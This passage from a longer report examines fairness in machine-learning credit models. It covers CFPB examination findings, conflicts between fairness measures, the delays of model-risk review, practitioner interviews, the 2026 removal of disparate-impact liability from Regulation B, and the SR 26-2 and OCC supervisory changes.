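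Relman Colfax warned that a lender that requires alternative models to be as accurate as its current one will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that even an elaborate testing process may then become "window-dressing". Developers build the current model to score as well as possible on the lender's chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse. Some alternatives do match the current model, so the warning is a little too strong as a general rule.

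### What federal examiners found in 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer regulator, did more than ask lenders to search for alternative models. Its examiners built some themselves. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of unnamed credit card and car lenders.

Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants at the card lenders had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants, and traced part of the gap to the scoring models. They then used open-source debiasing tools to build alternative models that kept each lender's credit strategy and machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully with comparable accuracy.

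The agency told these lenders to test for gaps, write down the business need each model served, set a standard for meeting it, and search for alternatives with methods suited to the model's complexity. If a lender cites accurate prediction of default as the need, it should record how each alternative affects that accuracy and why it chose its model. A validator could also use these records.

Some of the car lenders' models used more than 1,000 inputs, which nobody had adequately reviewed for fair lending risk before training. The lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without having to establish by how much. The CFPB told them to review inputs before use and to check whether less discriminatory models would meet their needs.

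These findings are the best evidence that newer tools work on models in use, because the examiners had access to the lenders' models and had no debiasing product to sell. But the CFPB didn't give approval rates, accuracy figures or the number of lenders, so an outsider can't tell whether "meaningfully" means a ratio that rises by 0.02 or by 0.10. It also called the alternatives "potential" and left the lenders to do full searches themselves.

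### When the measures disagree

Even a model that predicts repayment perfectly can fail the 0.80 benchmark. Suppose 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants would repay a loan, perhaps because the Black applicants have less family wealth to fall back on. A model that approves exactly those who would repay wrongly rejects no one in either group, but its adverse impact ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. To reach 0.80, the lender would have to approve four Black applicants who would default or turn down five white applicants who would repay.

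Gillis and colleagues measured wrongful rejections, while Relman Colfax measured approvals, so the sizes of their improvements aren't directly comparable. Some lenders avoid the conflict by comparing predictions with each group's past default rate and treating a model as low risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. This is convenient for the lender but doesn't show whether a less discriminatory model was available.

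*Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) describes another conflict, between equal outcomes and equal accuracy. A lender can make approval rates more equal by making noisy, inaccurate decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers, some of whom will then get loans they can't repay. The paper uses a simulation of lending to show that a regulator can weigh the two goals against each other instead of pursuing only one. Relman Colfax looked for harm from inaccurate decisions in its two alternatives to Upstart's model. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's did. Model 4 missed slightly more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

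A change that improves outcomes for one group can also worsen them for another. Relman Colfax, for example, would have rejected an alternative model that created a new, sizeable gap for women or older applicants. A suitable model becomes harder to find as more groups are considered.

### Errors in the estimates

Mistakes in estimated race tend to hide a gap. In the opening example, suppose 20% of the people whom the lender counts as Black are really white, and 5% of those it counts as white are really Black. If these people have the same approval rates as the rest of their true group, the lender will measure:

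- counted as Black: 0.80 × 45% + 0.20 × 60% = 48%
- counted as white: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 45% = 59.25%

The measured ratio is 0.81 and the true one is 0.75, so the lender would pass the 0.80 benchmark by mistake and might never start a search. The measured gap could instead be too wide if the method leaves out Black applicants with unusually high approval rates. Those in mostly white areas are the most likely to be miscounted. A validator can check the method on mortgage data, where many applicants have stated their race, although card applicants may differ from home buyers. Relman Colfax did not assess gaps for American Indian or multiracial applicants because the estimates for those groups were too poor to use.

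A training method that uses estimated race will also learn from the errors in those estimates. An adversary that predicts estimated race well may have learned to recognise neighbourhoods, and removing that information could help Black applicants in mostly white areas less than the measured gap suggests.

Lenders also train and test models only on borrowers they accepted. If an old model wrongly turned down many good Black applicants, the data contain no record of the mistake. A new model trained on those data may repeat it, and so may the alternatives. Gaps also typically widen when a bank tightens credit, according to Gillis and colleagues, so an alternative that reached 0.83 at approval could fall below 0.80 after a change in the cutoff, even if the model itself is unchanged.

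## Does slow review push developers away from fairness techniques?

The claim that slow review pushes developers away from fairness techniques comes from two short passages in the 2021 paper by Kurshan and colleagues. In one, they write that risk reviews frequently take "many months to sometimes years" even without ethics techniques, and that many development teams therefore feel pressure to avoid sophisticated ones. In the other, they write that some teams try to avoid these techniques when no regulator clearly requires them.

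Kurshan and colleagues base "many" and "some" on impressions. They did not survey developers, compare review times or describe any technique that a team dropped. They also write about AI ethics in general, which includes privacy and explainability as well as fairness.

For the length of reviews, the 2021 paper cites the 2020 paper by Kurshan and colleagues (reference 74). Three of the 2021 paper's four authors wrote that earlier paper. Its estimate of close to a year or longer isn't based on measurements, and "sometimes years" in the 2021 paper goes a little further. The 2021 paper cites no source for the effect on fairness work. That claim could still be true, since people who have been through these reviews may well know what their colleagues avoid. But the two papers amount to one piece of testimony, based on experience.

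### How a fairness technique could slow a review

Developers have to justify their design decisions to validators. According to Kurshan and colleagues, this means comparing the chosen fairness criterion with every viable alternative. If a team considers five ways of measuring the gap between groups and four ways of shrinking it, it has 20 combinations to discuss. Neither the team nor the validator has an industry standard for choosing among them.

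More analysis won't always settle the matter, because some measures of fairness conflict. Take the earlier example in which 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants would repay a loan. Suppose the developers want 90% of approved borrowers in each group to repay, and they want to reject only 10% of the good applicants in each group. A model that meets both goals makes these decisions:

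| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 of 80 | 54 of 60 |
| Would default, approved | 8 of 20 | 6 of 40 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

The model approves 40% of the white applicants who would default but only 15% of the Black ones. Its adverse impact ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. A committee member can object to either figure, and the developers can't fix that figure without giving up one of their two goals. Kurshan and colleagues cite proofs that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups have different repayment rates and the model makes some mistakes.

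A committee can also ask about a technique's long-term effects, because one that helps a protected group at first may later hurt it. Kurshan and colleagues say that banks don't allow many outside fairness tools for internal use, so a team might also have to get the software approved before it can test whether the technique works.

The work continues after approval. Kurshan and colleagues (2020) point out that each additional fairness measure means more data to extract by hand, more reports and more committee reviews.

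### How large could the delay be?

In the earlier example of four six-week reviews, a model that fails any of them returns to the start. If an unfamiliar technique lowers the chance of passing each review from 0.8 to 0.7, the average time to pass all four rises from 43 weeks to 63. A developer with a launch date to meet would have good reason to leave the technique out.

But the extra 20 weeks applies only if the technique makes every committee more likely to object. If only one committee is affected, the average rises to 45 weeks when that committee meets first and 49 weeks when it meets last. The increase is also smaller if reviewers work faster on a model they have seen before. With repeat reviews of two weeks instead of six, the average rises only from 30 weeks to 37, even if all four committees are more sceptical.

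A fairness technique could even save time. As calculated earlier, a model takes 57 weeks on average to pass all four reviews if it has a 0.9 chance of passing each of the first three but a 0.5 chance of passing the last, a fair lending review. The last chance might be low because of a wide gap between groups. A debiased version might be harder to explain, so that it has a 0.85 chance of passing each of the first three reviews, but have a 0.8 chance of passing the last. It would take 39 weeks on average.

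Slow reviews discourage fairness techniques only if committees are more suspicious of an unfamiliar method than of a wide gap between groups. If the fair lending committee regularly rejected models with wide gaps, the prospect of restarting the review would give developers a reason to address the gap early. Whether the committee rejects such models depends on the bank's lawyers and managers, and on what they expect from regulators.

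### What practitioners said

The interview study by Black and colleagues is the best evidence on why lenders use the techniques they do. They contacted more than 100 people and interviewed 35 from dozens of organisations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for outside firms such as vendors, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators.

Most participants who discussed how they reduce gaps named drop-one analysis as their main method. A former regulator said that changing the inputs is generally as far as companies go. Yet most participants thought complex models required newer methods, and one engineer called drop-one an old method that no longer works. So lenders were using drop-one for some reason other than their staff thinking it was best.

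Participants gave several reasons, and the published findings do not include slow approval among them.

**Fear of disparate treatment claims.** Many firms interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean that data on race or sex should play no part in developing a model, even if the finished model never uses it. That interpretation rules out adversarial debiasing and most other methods that change how a model is trained. A participant from an outside firm said that regulators "haven't fully signed off" on many such methods. When an engineer proposed changes, the fair lending department replied that its existing methods were good enough. The engineer thought the department had little room to agree because its position was that the firm was already doing everything the law required.

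Many lenders separate model developers from fairness testing by giving data on protected groups only to the second line. Some also withhold the test results from developers. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, which led to an inefficient back and forth. A lawyer said it takes a lot of time to explain a model to another team well enough for that team to test it.

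One lender has partly relaxed the separation between model developers and data on race with an automatic tool that estimates the gap between groups without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often developers can run the tool, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could start to infer the group data from the results. Some firms now let one first-line team build the best-performing model and then test it for disparate impact as a separate step. Progress is slow, and one engineer cited the separation as part of the reason for leaving a company.

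Business managers decide whether to adopt a less discriminatory model, with advice from the fair lending team. An executive can conclude that the alternative isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk of using the original. Managers also largely decide how much performance an alternative may lose, usually case by case. One lawyer said modelling teams insisted that an alternative perform equally well, and a former regulator had seen several companies accept no loss.

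Regulators expected lenders to test their models and look for alternatives, but gave little guidance on how. Some firms took this as permission to experiment, while others did the minimum and concentrated on documents that would satisfy an examiner. At one bank, staff often did not test credit models with ordinary inputs, partly because they weren't sure what they would change.

The first two reasons are specific to fairness work, but the other two could hold back almost any improvement that costs money and has no clear legal standard.

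### Why accept a loss from drift but not for fairness?

Two participants complained that firms are inconsistent about performance. One asked why a firm will let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it but won't accept a similar loss to reduce disparate impact. The same participant had seen modellers reject alternatives with a KS of 0.48 or 0.49 because the original had 0.50. KS, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and borrowers who repay, so a higher value means the model separates them better. The other participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC (also called the AUROC) was meaningful. In Lin and Wang's experiment, changing only the random seed moved the AUC far more than that.

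The complaint has a partial answer. Suppose a bank retrains its model when the KS has fallen by 5%, from 0.50 to 0.475. An alternative model starts at 0.49, and both lose 0.01 a year. The original reaches the limit after two and a half years and the alternative after one and a half, so the bank would have to rebuild the alternative and put the new version through review a year sooner. Slow approval would therefore make even a small loss of performance matter more, though no participant is reported to have made this argument.

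The complaint is still mostly right. A bank that keeps lending with a KS of 0.48 has shown that it considers 0.48 good enough, so it can hardly say that an alternative with 0.49 doesn't meet its business needs. It can say that the alternative costs more, but then it should estimate the cost and compare it with the reduction in the gap. It could also measure the 5% from each model's own starting point. Both models would then last about two and a half years.

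### Lenders that went further

Some lenders did use advanced methods. One engineer's firm searched the whole range of possible designs, within a budget, by varying the inputs and settings of many candidate models. It used data on protected groups to score the candidates but not to train them, and its legal and compliance staff accepted that separation. Other participants described searching thousands of models for the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Another engineer's firm used adversarial debiasing.

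These cases show that approval is possible, but not how long it took or how many other teams gave up. Black and colleagues left out details about participants' employers to protect the participants, so readers can't tell which firms were banks with a full model risk process. A lender that isn't a bank must still obey fair lending law but may have had no supervisor applying SR 11-7.

Upstart is a useful comparison because it is not a bank. It cited cost, not approval time, as its reason for limiting its use of adversarial debiasing.

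### Weighing the causes

The causes predict different things, which gives some basis for comparing them:

| Possible cause | What it would discourage most | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approval | Any unfamiliar method with many choices to defend | Faster repeat reviews, or approval of a method in advance |
| Fear of disparate treatment claims | Methods that use group data in training | A clear legal ruling |
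| Wall between teams | Fixing a gap during development | Letting developers see test results |
| Business control | Adopting an alternative that costs money | A fixed rule on acceptable loss |
| Unclear expectations | Anything beyond the minimum | Specific guidance from regulators |

Participants who had gone beyond drop-one mostly described searches that used group data only to compare finished models. Fear of disparate treatment claims explains this better than slow approval does. A search through thousands of models gives validators a lot to question, so if delay were the main obstacle, lenders would probably avoid searches about as much as they avoid adversarial debiasing. The firm that adopted adversarial debiasing is an exception, and a few interviews can't establish a pattern for the industry.

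The lack of complaints about approval time is weaker evidence than it looks. Black and colleagues planned to ask engineers about barriers to finding fairer models and how long fairness testing takes, so participants had a chance to mention approval time. But the interview guides contain no question about whether slow approval discourages developers from using a technique. The researchers' list of themes for sorting the answers includes financial cost, legal risk and model validation, but not review time. Because they were studying the effect of regulation, they may have passed over remarks about schedules. They also interviewed no one from smaller institutions, and they warn that participants may have given accounts that made themselves or their employers look good.

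Kurshan and colleagues themselves describe one of the rival causes, writing that business units control most design decisions and that development teams have very limited power. If so, faster review would help only where managers already wanted a fairer model or left the choice to the developers.

Several of the causes also slow review. Validators ask for more comparisons when no regulator has said which measure to use, and models go back and forth between teams because of the wall. A developer may experience these delays as slow review. Removing two committees could speed up review, but if the bank's lawyers still objected to using group data in training, the developer would still have only drop-one.

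On the present evidence, business control and fear of disparate treatment claims probably matter more than delay. Several people in different roles described each of them, whereas the claim about delay comes from one group of authors. Delay may plausibly contribute too, particularly for teams that have legal approval and a manager willing to pay. The critics are also right in a broader sense, because the wall follows the division between first and second line that underlies model risk management. The wall hinders fairness work mainly by blocking information, which would remain a problem even if every committee met its deadline.

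### Supervision as a reason to do the work

Participants told Black and colleagues that regulators were the main reason fairness testing happened at all. One lawyer said the firm would not do its review without the legal risk. That risk came more from examinations than from lawsuits. Bank examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, while the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. News of a regulatory settlement also helped fair lending teams argue internally for higher standards.

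Regulatory examinations also limited fairness work. One engineer said firms tested mainly for gaps by race and sex because they believed that satisfied regulators, although the law protects other groups too. Kurshan and colleagues complain at length about the burden of review, but they also conclude that financial firms will find it very hard to reach any ethics goals without regulation.

Much of this pressure has since disappeared at the federal level. Within months of its January 2025 report on card and car lenders, the CFPB wrote in a memo that it would no longer assess bias based solely on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues say this essentially ended its review of disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC)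 recounts in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* (2026). NCLC opposes the change.

Fair lending examinations changed before the rules did. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB wrote in its spring 2026 report to Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says the new rule followed other federal steps to curb fair lending supervision, including the removal of references to disparate impact.

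### The new Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 is the main federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through a neutral policy with discriminatory results. The CFPB proposed removing the test on 13 November 2025 and gave the public 32 days to respond. It received about 64,500 comments and said most of them opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). State attorneys general were among the opponents. The agency published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, largely as proposed, and it took effect on 21 July.

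Under the new text, neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic can still break the law, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people. Lenders therefore still have reason under Regulation B to review a model's inputs for proxies, but much less reason to measure approval gaps or search for a less discriminatory model.

The CFPB defends the change mainly as the best reading of the statute. It also argues that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns by encouraging lenders to balance outcomes by race, and may deter policies that would expand access to credit. Russell Vought, the agency's acting director, wrote that lenders should answer for how they treat people and "not for the statistical results of their policies", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending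 laws*.

On 27 May 2026, two non-profit groups and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination sued in Washington, DC. They argue in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that ECOA does cover disparate impact, that Congress twice rejected bills to limit it to intentional discrimination, and that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, is one of the firms representing them.

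The complaint from BLDS and SolasAI also contains some early evidence about demand for fairness testing. BLDS carries out statistical reviews, and SolasAI sells software for finding and reducing bias in models. Both say clients have cut spending on their services. SolasAI adds that some prospective clients paused contract talks in anticipation of the rule, and that it had to delay raising capital.

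The companies making these allegations have to show harm in order to sue, and they give no figures. But the allegations fit what participants told Black and colleagues about the importance of regulators. If clients did cut back, shorter reviews can hardly explain it, since banks had little time to change their review processes by May.

The rule may also make lenders more afraid of disparate treatment claims. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce suggest that lenders may stop voluntarily looking for and reducing disparate impact, because the CFPB might treat this as illegal discrimination. A bank that once worried about using race during training may now worry about a search that uses race only to compare finished models. But the Innovation Council, an industry group whose members include Upstart, told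 the CFPB that disparate impact liability offers a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination.

### What pressure remains

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so lenders are now subject to it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the judge has scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

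A regulation can't settle what the statute means. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that ECOA prohibits disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor writes that the Supreme Court could quite possibly decide otherwise, because the statute lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgage lenders, though not to card or car lenders, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that act in 2015.

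State law also adds pressure. Leung (2026), who writes about compliance, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact. National lenders may find it simplest to keep one testing programme for all their customers. Kurshan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a bank using a model in several territories prefers one designed for the territory with the most conservative rules.

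But state law may not replace federal examinations. State agencies generally can't examine national banks, so for those banks the pressure would come mostly from lawsuits, which participants said worried them less. Without examiners asking to see test results, a lender could also keep the records it needs to defend itself in court and stop looking for better models.

### What would separate delay from the other causes

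A bank's review records could show whether models with advanced fairness techniques take longer to approve than models without them. The comparison would have to cover models in the same risk tier with the same use. Even then, the techniques might not be the cause of a delay, because developers may choose them for models with the widest gaps between groups, which would face more questions anyway.

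The records would also miss the main effect, because a developer who avoids a technique to escape the expected delay never submits it for review. To measure this effect, banks would have to ask developers, before they submit a model, which techniques they considered and why they dropped any of them. A few dozen honest answers would be more useful here than more data on average review times.

A trial would be more convincing. Suppose a bank divides its new credit-model projects at random into four groups. In some, validators approve a debiasing method in advance, so that developers don't have to defend it each time. In some, lawyers give written clearance to use the method. The share of projects that use it might turn out like this:

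| | Usual review | Method approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No legal clearance | 10% | 12% |
| Legal clearance | 30% | 45% |

With these invented figures, faster approval alone would add only 2 percentage points, while legal clearance alone would add 20. After legal clearance, faster approval would add another 15, so delay would be a real obstacle, but mainly once the legal one was gone. If the top right figure were 40% instead, Kurshan and colleagues would be right that slow review is a major cause by itself.

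Few banks are likely to run such a trial, and the regulatory changes of 2026 are a poor substitute because they happened at almost the same time. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April, five days before the CFPB published its rule. If reviews get faster but lenders use fewer fairness techniques, the loss of legal pressure probably outweighed any benefit from speed. Greater use despite weaker federal pressure would be strong evidence that slow review had discouraged these techniques, but researchers would first have to rule out state law and cheaper software as the cause.

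## What do current supervisory rules require, and which harms do they count?

In the United States, the review of a machine-learning credit model now falls under SR 26-2, which leaves much more to a bank's judgement than SR 11-7 did. The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued it jointly, and they define model risk in it by the financial damage a model can cause. A bank that follows the text closely could therefore pay little attention to a profitable model that treats some applicants badly.

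### What SR 26-2 asks of banks

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. The guidance can still apply to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. A quantitative method now counts only if it is "complex" and draws on statistical, economic or financial theory. Mathematical theory alone is no longer enough, and the agencies excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theory.

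The principles still cover a boosted-tree credit score, because a footnote applies them to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces new content such as text, and agentic AI plans and carries out tasks in several steps. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance.

The definition is less clear in borderline cases. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) suggests that the definition may exclude k-means clustering, a machine-learning method that puts similar customers together. Lending rules can fall outside it too. Suppose a bank rejects anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, then scores everyone else with boosted trees. The address rule may widen the gap between groups as much as the score does, but only the score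 is clearly a model.

The agencies describe a model's risk in terms of three things:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity, the number of critical assumptions and the weaknesses of the data, so boosted trees would normally rate higher than a scorecard.
- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure it, for example by the size of the portfolio.
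- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, which the bank considers when judging inherent risk. The agencies give no formula or set number of tiers. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to record that the model exists, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

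Validation keeps its three parts, but the agencies describe them much more briefly and no longer ask for a review of every model at least once a year. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, they can use it earlier, provided they tell the people affected about its limitations and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, a bank facing a new kind of payment fraud could start using a retrained model within days, at first only on payments below a certain size. CRA advises banks to use models before validation only rarely and to set a deadline for finishing it, though the agencies set none.

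### Guidance without criticism

A bank can depart from the guidance without breaking a rule. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

That last term has since changed too. On 27 August, the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines it and revises how examiners issue "matters requiring attention", the notices that tell a bank to fix a problem (OCC, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, out of concern that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

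SR 11-7 did not have the force of law either, but banks complained that examiners treated it as binding. The new guidance is much more explicit about being non-binding, but its effect still depends on what examiners ask for. IBM, which sells software to banks, expects examiners to look at how a bank justifies its tiers. A cautious bank may keep writing the same documents for a while.

### What gets easier for machine learning

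The most useful change is that the Federal Reserve and OCC now accept different ways to assess conceptual soundness for different models. Reviewing a model's theory may matter for some, while interpretability measures or a comparison with other models "may be more practical" for others. A validator no longer has to look for a theory behind boosted trees that were built without one. Sudjianto and Zhang had already recommended both alternatives, so the guidance has partly caught up with practice.

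The agencies don't name any interpretability measure or say how stable its results should be. SHAP and LIME can give a validator different lists of important inputs for the same model, and a bank could present either list as evidence. The agencies also don't say how much a complex model should outperform a simpler one, or how to choose among equally accurate models that disagree about individual applicants.

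The new guidance also suits models that change often better. When a bank validates a model now depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, so it can check a fraud model after each retraining and a stable scorecard less often. The agencies leave open whether an approval covers a particular set of decision trees or the procedure that builds them. A bank could decide that it covers the procedure, and failing to follow the guidance would not by itself expose the bank to criticism. The bank would still have to wait a year or more to learn whether new borrowers repay.

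Lighter treatment of immaterial models could shorten queues. In the earlier example, a team can validate 50 models a year and receives 44, and each model takes about nine weeks to get through, most of it waiting. If the bank decides that four of the 44 need only monitoring, the average drops to about five weeks. A boosted-tree model would then reach its validator sooner, even if its own review took just as long.

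SR 26-2 leaves other causes of delay in place. It does not tell banks to merge the series of committees that Kurshan and colleagues describe, which the agencies did not create, or to stop restarting reviews. It also can't supply validators who understand machine learning. Orrick notes that the agencies now put less weight on formal independence because they judge a validation by the rigour of the review rather than the organisation chart. This might let a bank borrow an expert from another modelling team, provided the expert is independent enough to be objective.

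CRA sees stricter requirements for models bought from vendors, because banks must understand their design, development data and performance even when the code is secret. CRA sells help with this work, and the change is smaller than it suggests. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, already applied validation equally to vendor models.

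SR 26-2 gives no help to developers who want to use a newer fairness technique, because it does not mention discrimination, fair lending or consumers. A team that proposes adversarial debiasing, for example, still has to defend its measure of fairness, its use of group data and any loss of accuracy without a standard from the agencies.

### From "adverse consequences" to financial ones

In 2011 the Federal Reserve defined model risk as the "potential for adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Those consequences could include financial loss, poor business decisions or damage to the bank's reputation. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences".

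The extra word matters less than it may seem, because SR 11-7, the 2011 letter, was also mainly concerned with the bank. Its three examples of harm were all to the bank, not to its customers. It didn't mention discrimination, and it called for more rigour where a failure would be particularly harmful to the bank's "financial condition".

Still, the old definition was open-ended enough for a validator to argue that wrongly rejecting good applicants was an adverse consequence in itself, or that news of it would hurt the bank's reputation. Regulators had ruled out the second argument before they issued SR 26-2. The OCC announced in March 2025 that it would stop examining for reputational risk, and the Federal Reserve dropped it from its examination programmes in June 2025. The OCC and the FDIC put the change into a final rule in April 2026.

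The introduction to the new text also leaves room for other harms, since it mentions financial loss, reporting errors and flawed decisions "among other types of risk events". A bank that wants to count harm to applicants can cite that phrase, but the formal definition does not require banks to count it.

### An accurate model that fails one group

An invented example shows what the financial measures can miss. A bank with $60 billion in assets uses boosted trees to decide on personal loans of $5,000. It has 9,000 white applicants and 1,000 Black applicants in a year, and 80% of each group would repay. The model treats a short credit history as a warning sign, and more of the Black applicants have one. Its decisions are as follows:

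| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 6,840 of 7,200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Would default, approved | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Approved borrowers who default | 90 of 6,930 (1.3%) | 6 of 486 (1.2%) |

The model makes the right decision for 92% of applicants. If the bank lent to everyone, 20% would default, but only 1.3% of approved borrowers do. Black and white applicants are equally likely to repay, yet the model rejects 40% of the Black applicants who would repay, compared with 5% of the white ones. The adverse impact ratio is 0.63, below the common benchmark of 0.80.

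Outcomes analysis would not reveal the harm, because approved borrowers default at almost the same rate in both groups and the bank never learns that 320 of the Black applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The bank would lose little money even if it did know. If each repaid loan earns $400, approving 95% of the creditworthy Black applicants would add 280 loans and $112,000 in earnings. All the loans together total about $37 million, or 0.06% of the bank's assets.

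The model's exposure is therefore very low. But its purpose, helping the bank manage credit risk, supports a higher tier, and the bank has to decide how much weight to give exposure and purpose. It could reasonably put the model in a low or middle tier. If the bank made 100 times as many loans with the same error rates, exposure would be $3.7 billion and the model would almost certainly be in the top tier. Validators would then test it more thoroughly, but a definition of risk based on financial consequences would give them no more reason to compare the two groups.

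A bank can count the gap indirectly, through the expected cost of a lawsuit. If a settlement would cost $20 million and the bank puts the chance of one at 2% a year, the expected cost is $400,000 a year, which is more than the lost earnings. If weaker enforcement reduces the chance to 0.5%, the model's measured risk falls by three-quarters, to $100,000 a year, even though it still rejects the same 320 people.

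CRA points out that fair lending failures often have legal consequences that lead to financial ones, and it advises banks to weigh both when judging materiality. SR 26-2 allows this, but a bank that counts legal consequences only as expected legal costs will still give the model a lower materiality rating whenever a lawsuit becomes less likely.

### The end of the credit scoring bulletin

On the day the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, along with the appendix on compliance. The OCC noted that the bulletin predated the 2011 guidance and covered credit score modelling, but gave no reason specific to fair lending.

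The appendix had covered both loan losses and discrimination, so an examiner using it to check a scorecard's accuracy also had the fair lending questions in the same document. The OCC told banks there to avoid variables that barely affect the score but put a protected group at a statistically significant disadvantage. That advice would suit the car lenders the CFPB examined whose models had more than 1,000 inputs, since many of those inputs probably add very little.

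The withdrawal also removes some advice that could have hindered fairness work. In 1997 the OCC warned that it would look closely at banks that replaced or reweighted variables a vendor had found predictive. This might have discouraged developers from changing a model's inputs to narrow a disparity. The "understandable relationship" test, which was a poor fit for boosted trees, is gone too.

The bulletin described law that exists independently of it. ECOA and Regulation B, for example, still prohibit lenders from scoring applicants by race. But banks and examiners lost a federal text that explained how to check a credit model for both kinds of harm.

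### Is this a job for compliance?

Defenders of the narrow definition reasonably reply that model risk guidance doesn't have to cover every harm, because fair lending law applies whatever a validator concludes, and banks have compliance teams and lawyers to deal with it. Most validators have no training to judge whether a gap between groups is legal, and making them do so would add another subject to reviews that developers already find too long. The agencies also expressly kept their power to act against violations of law.

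This reply was stronger before 2026. Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, and the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover an ordinary personal loan. The bank in the example didn't intend to disadvantage anyone when it let its model use the length of applicants' credit histories, so its compliance team could conclude that the model meets the current federal regulation, while its validators conclude that it poses little financial risk. State law, a court's reading of ECOA or the bank's own policy might still lead someone to act, but neither team would have a clear federal instruction to measure the gap.

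Compliance staff depend on other teams to tell them how a model works. If the bank puts a model in a low tier, its validators may do little more than monitor the model's performance, and compliance staff will have less information. A bank could fix this without a rule change by giving the fair lending team a say in which tier a model gets, or by rating models separately for their effect on customers.

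### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

SR 26-2 does not cover generative and agentic AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks. By June, supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

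The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives its examiners a framework for those questions. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their future promise. The agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has 16 components grouped under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that reads loan applications, asks for missing documents and approves small loans. An examiner might ask:

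- what the bank allows the agent to do, and which data it can use
- what would happen to applicants and to the bank if it made a mistake
- whether an employee approves each decision, or watches the agent and can step in
- who answers for the agent's decisions
- how the bank would stop the agent and keep lending if it failed
- how the bank knows that its controls still work

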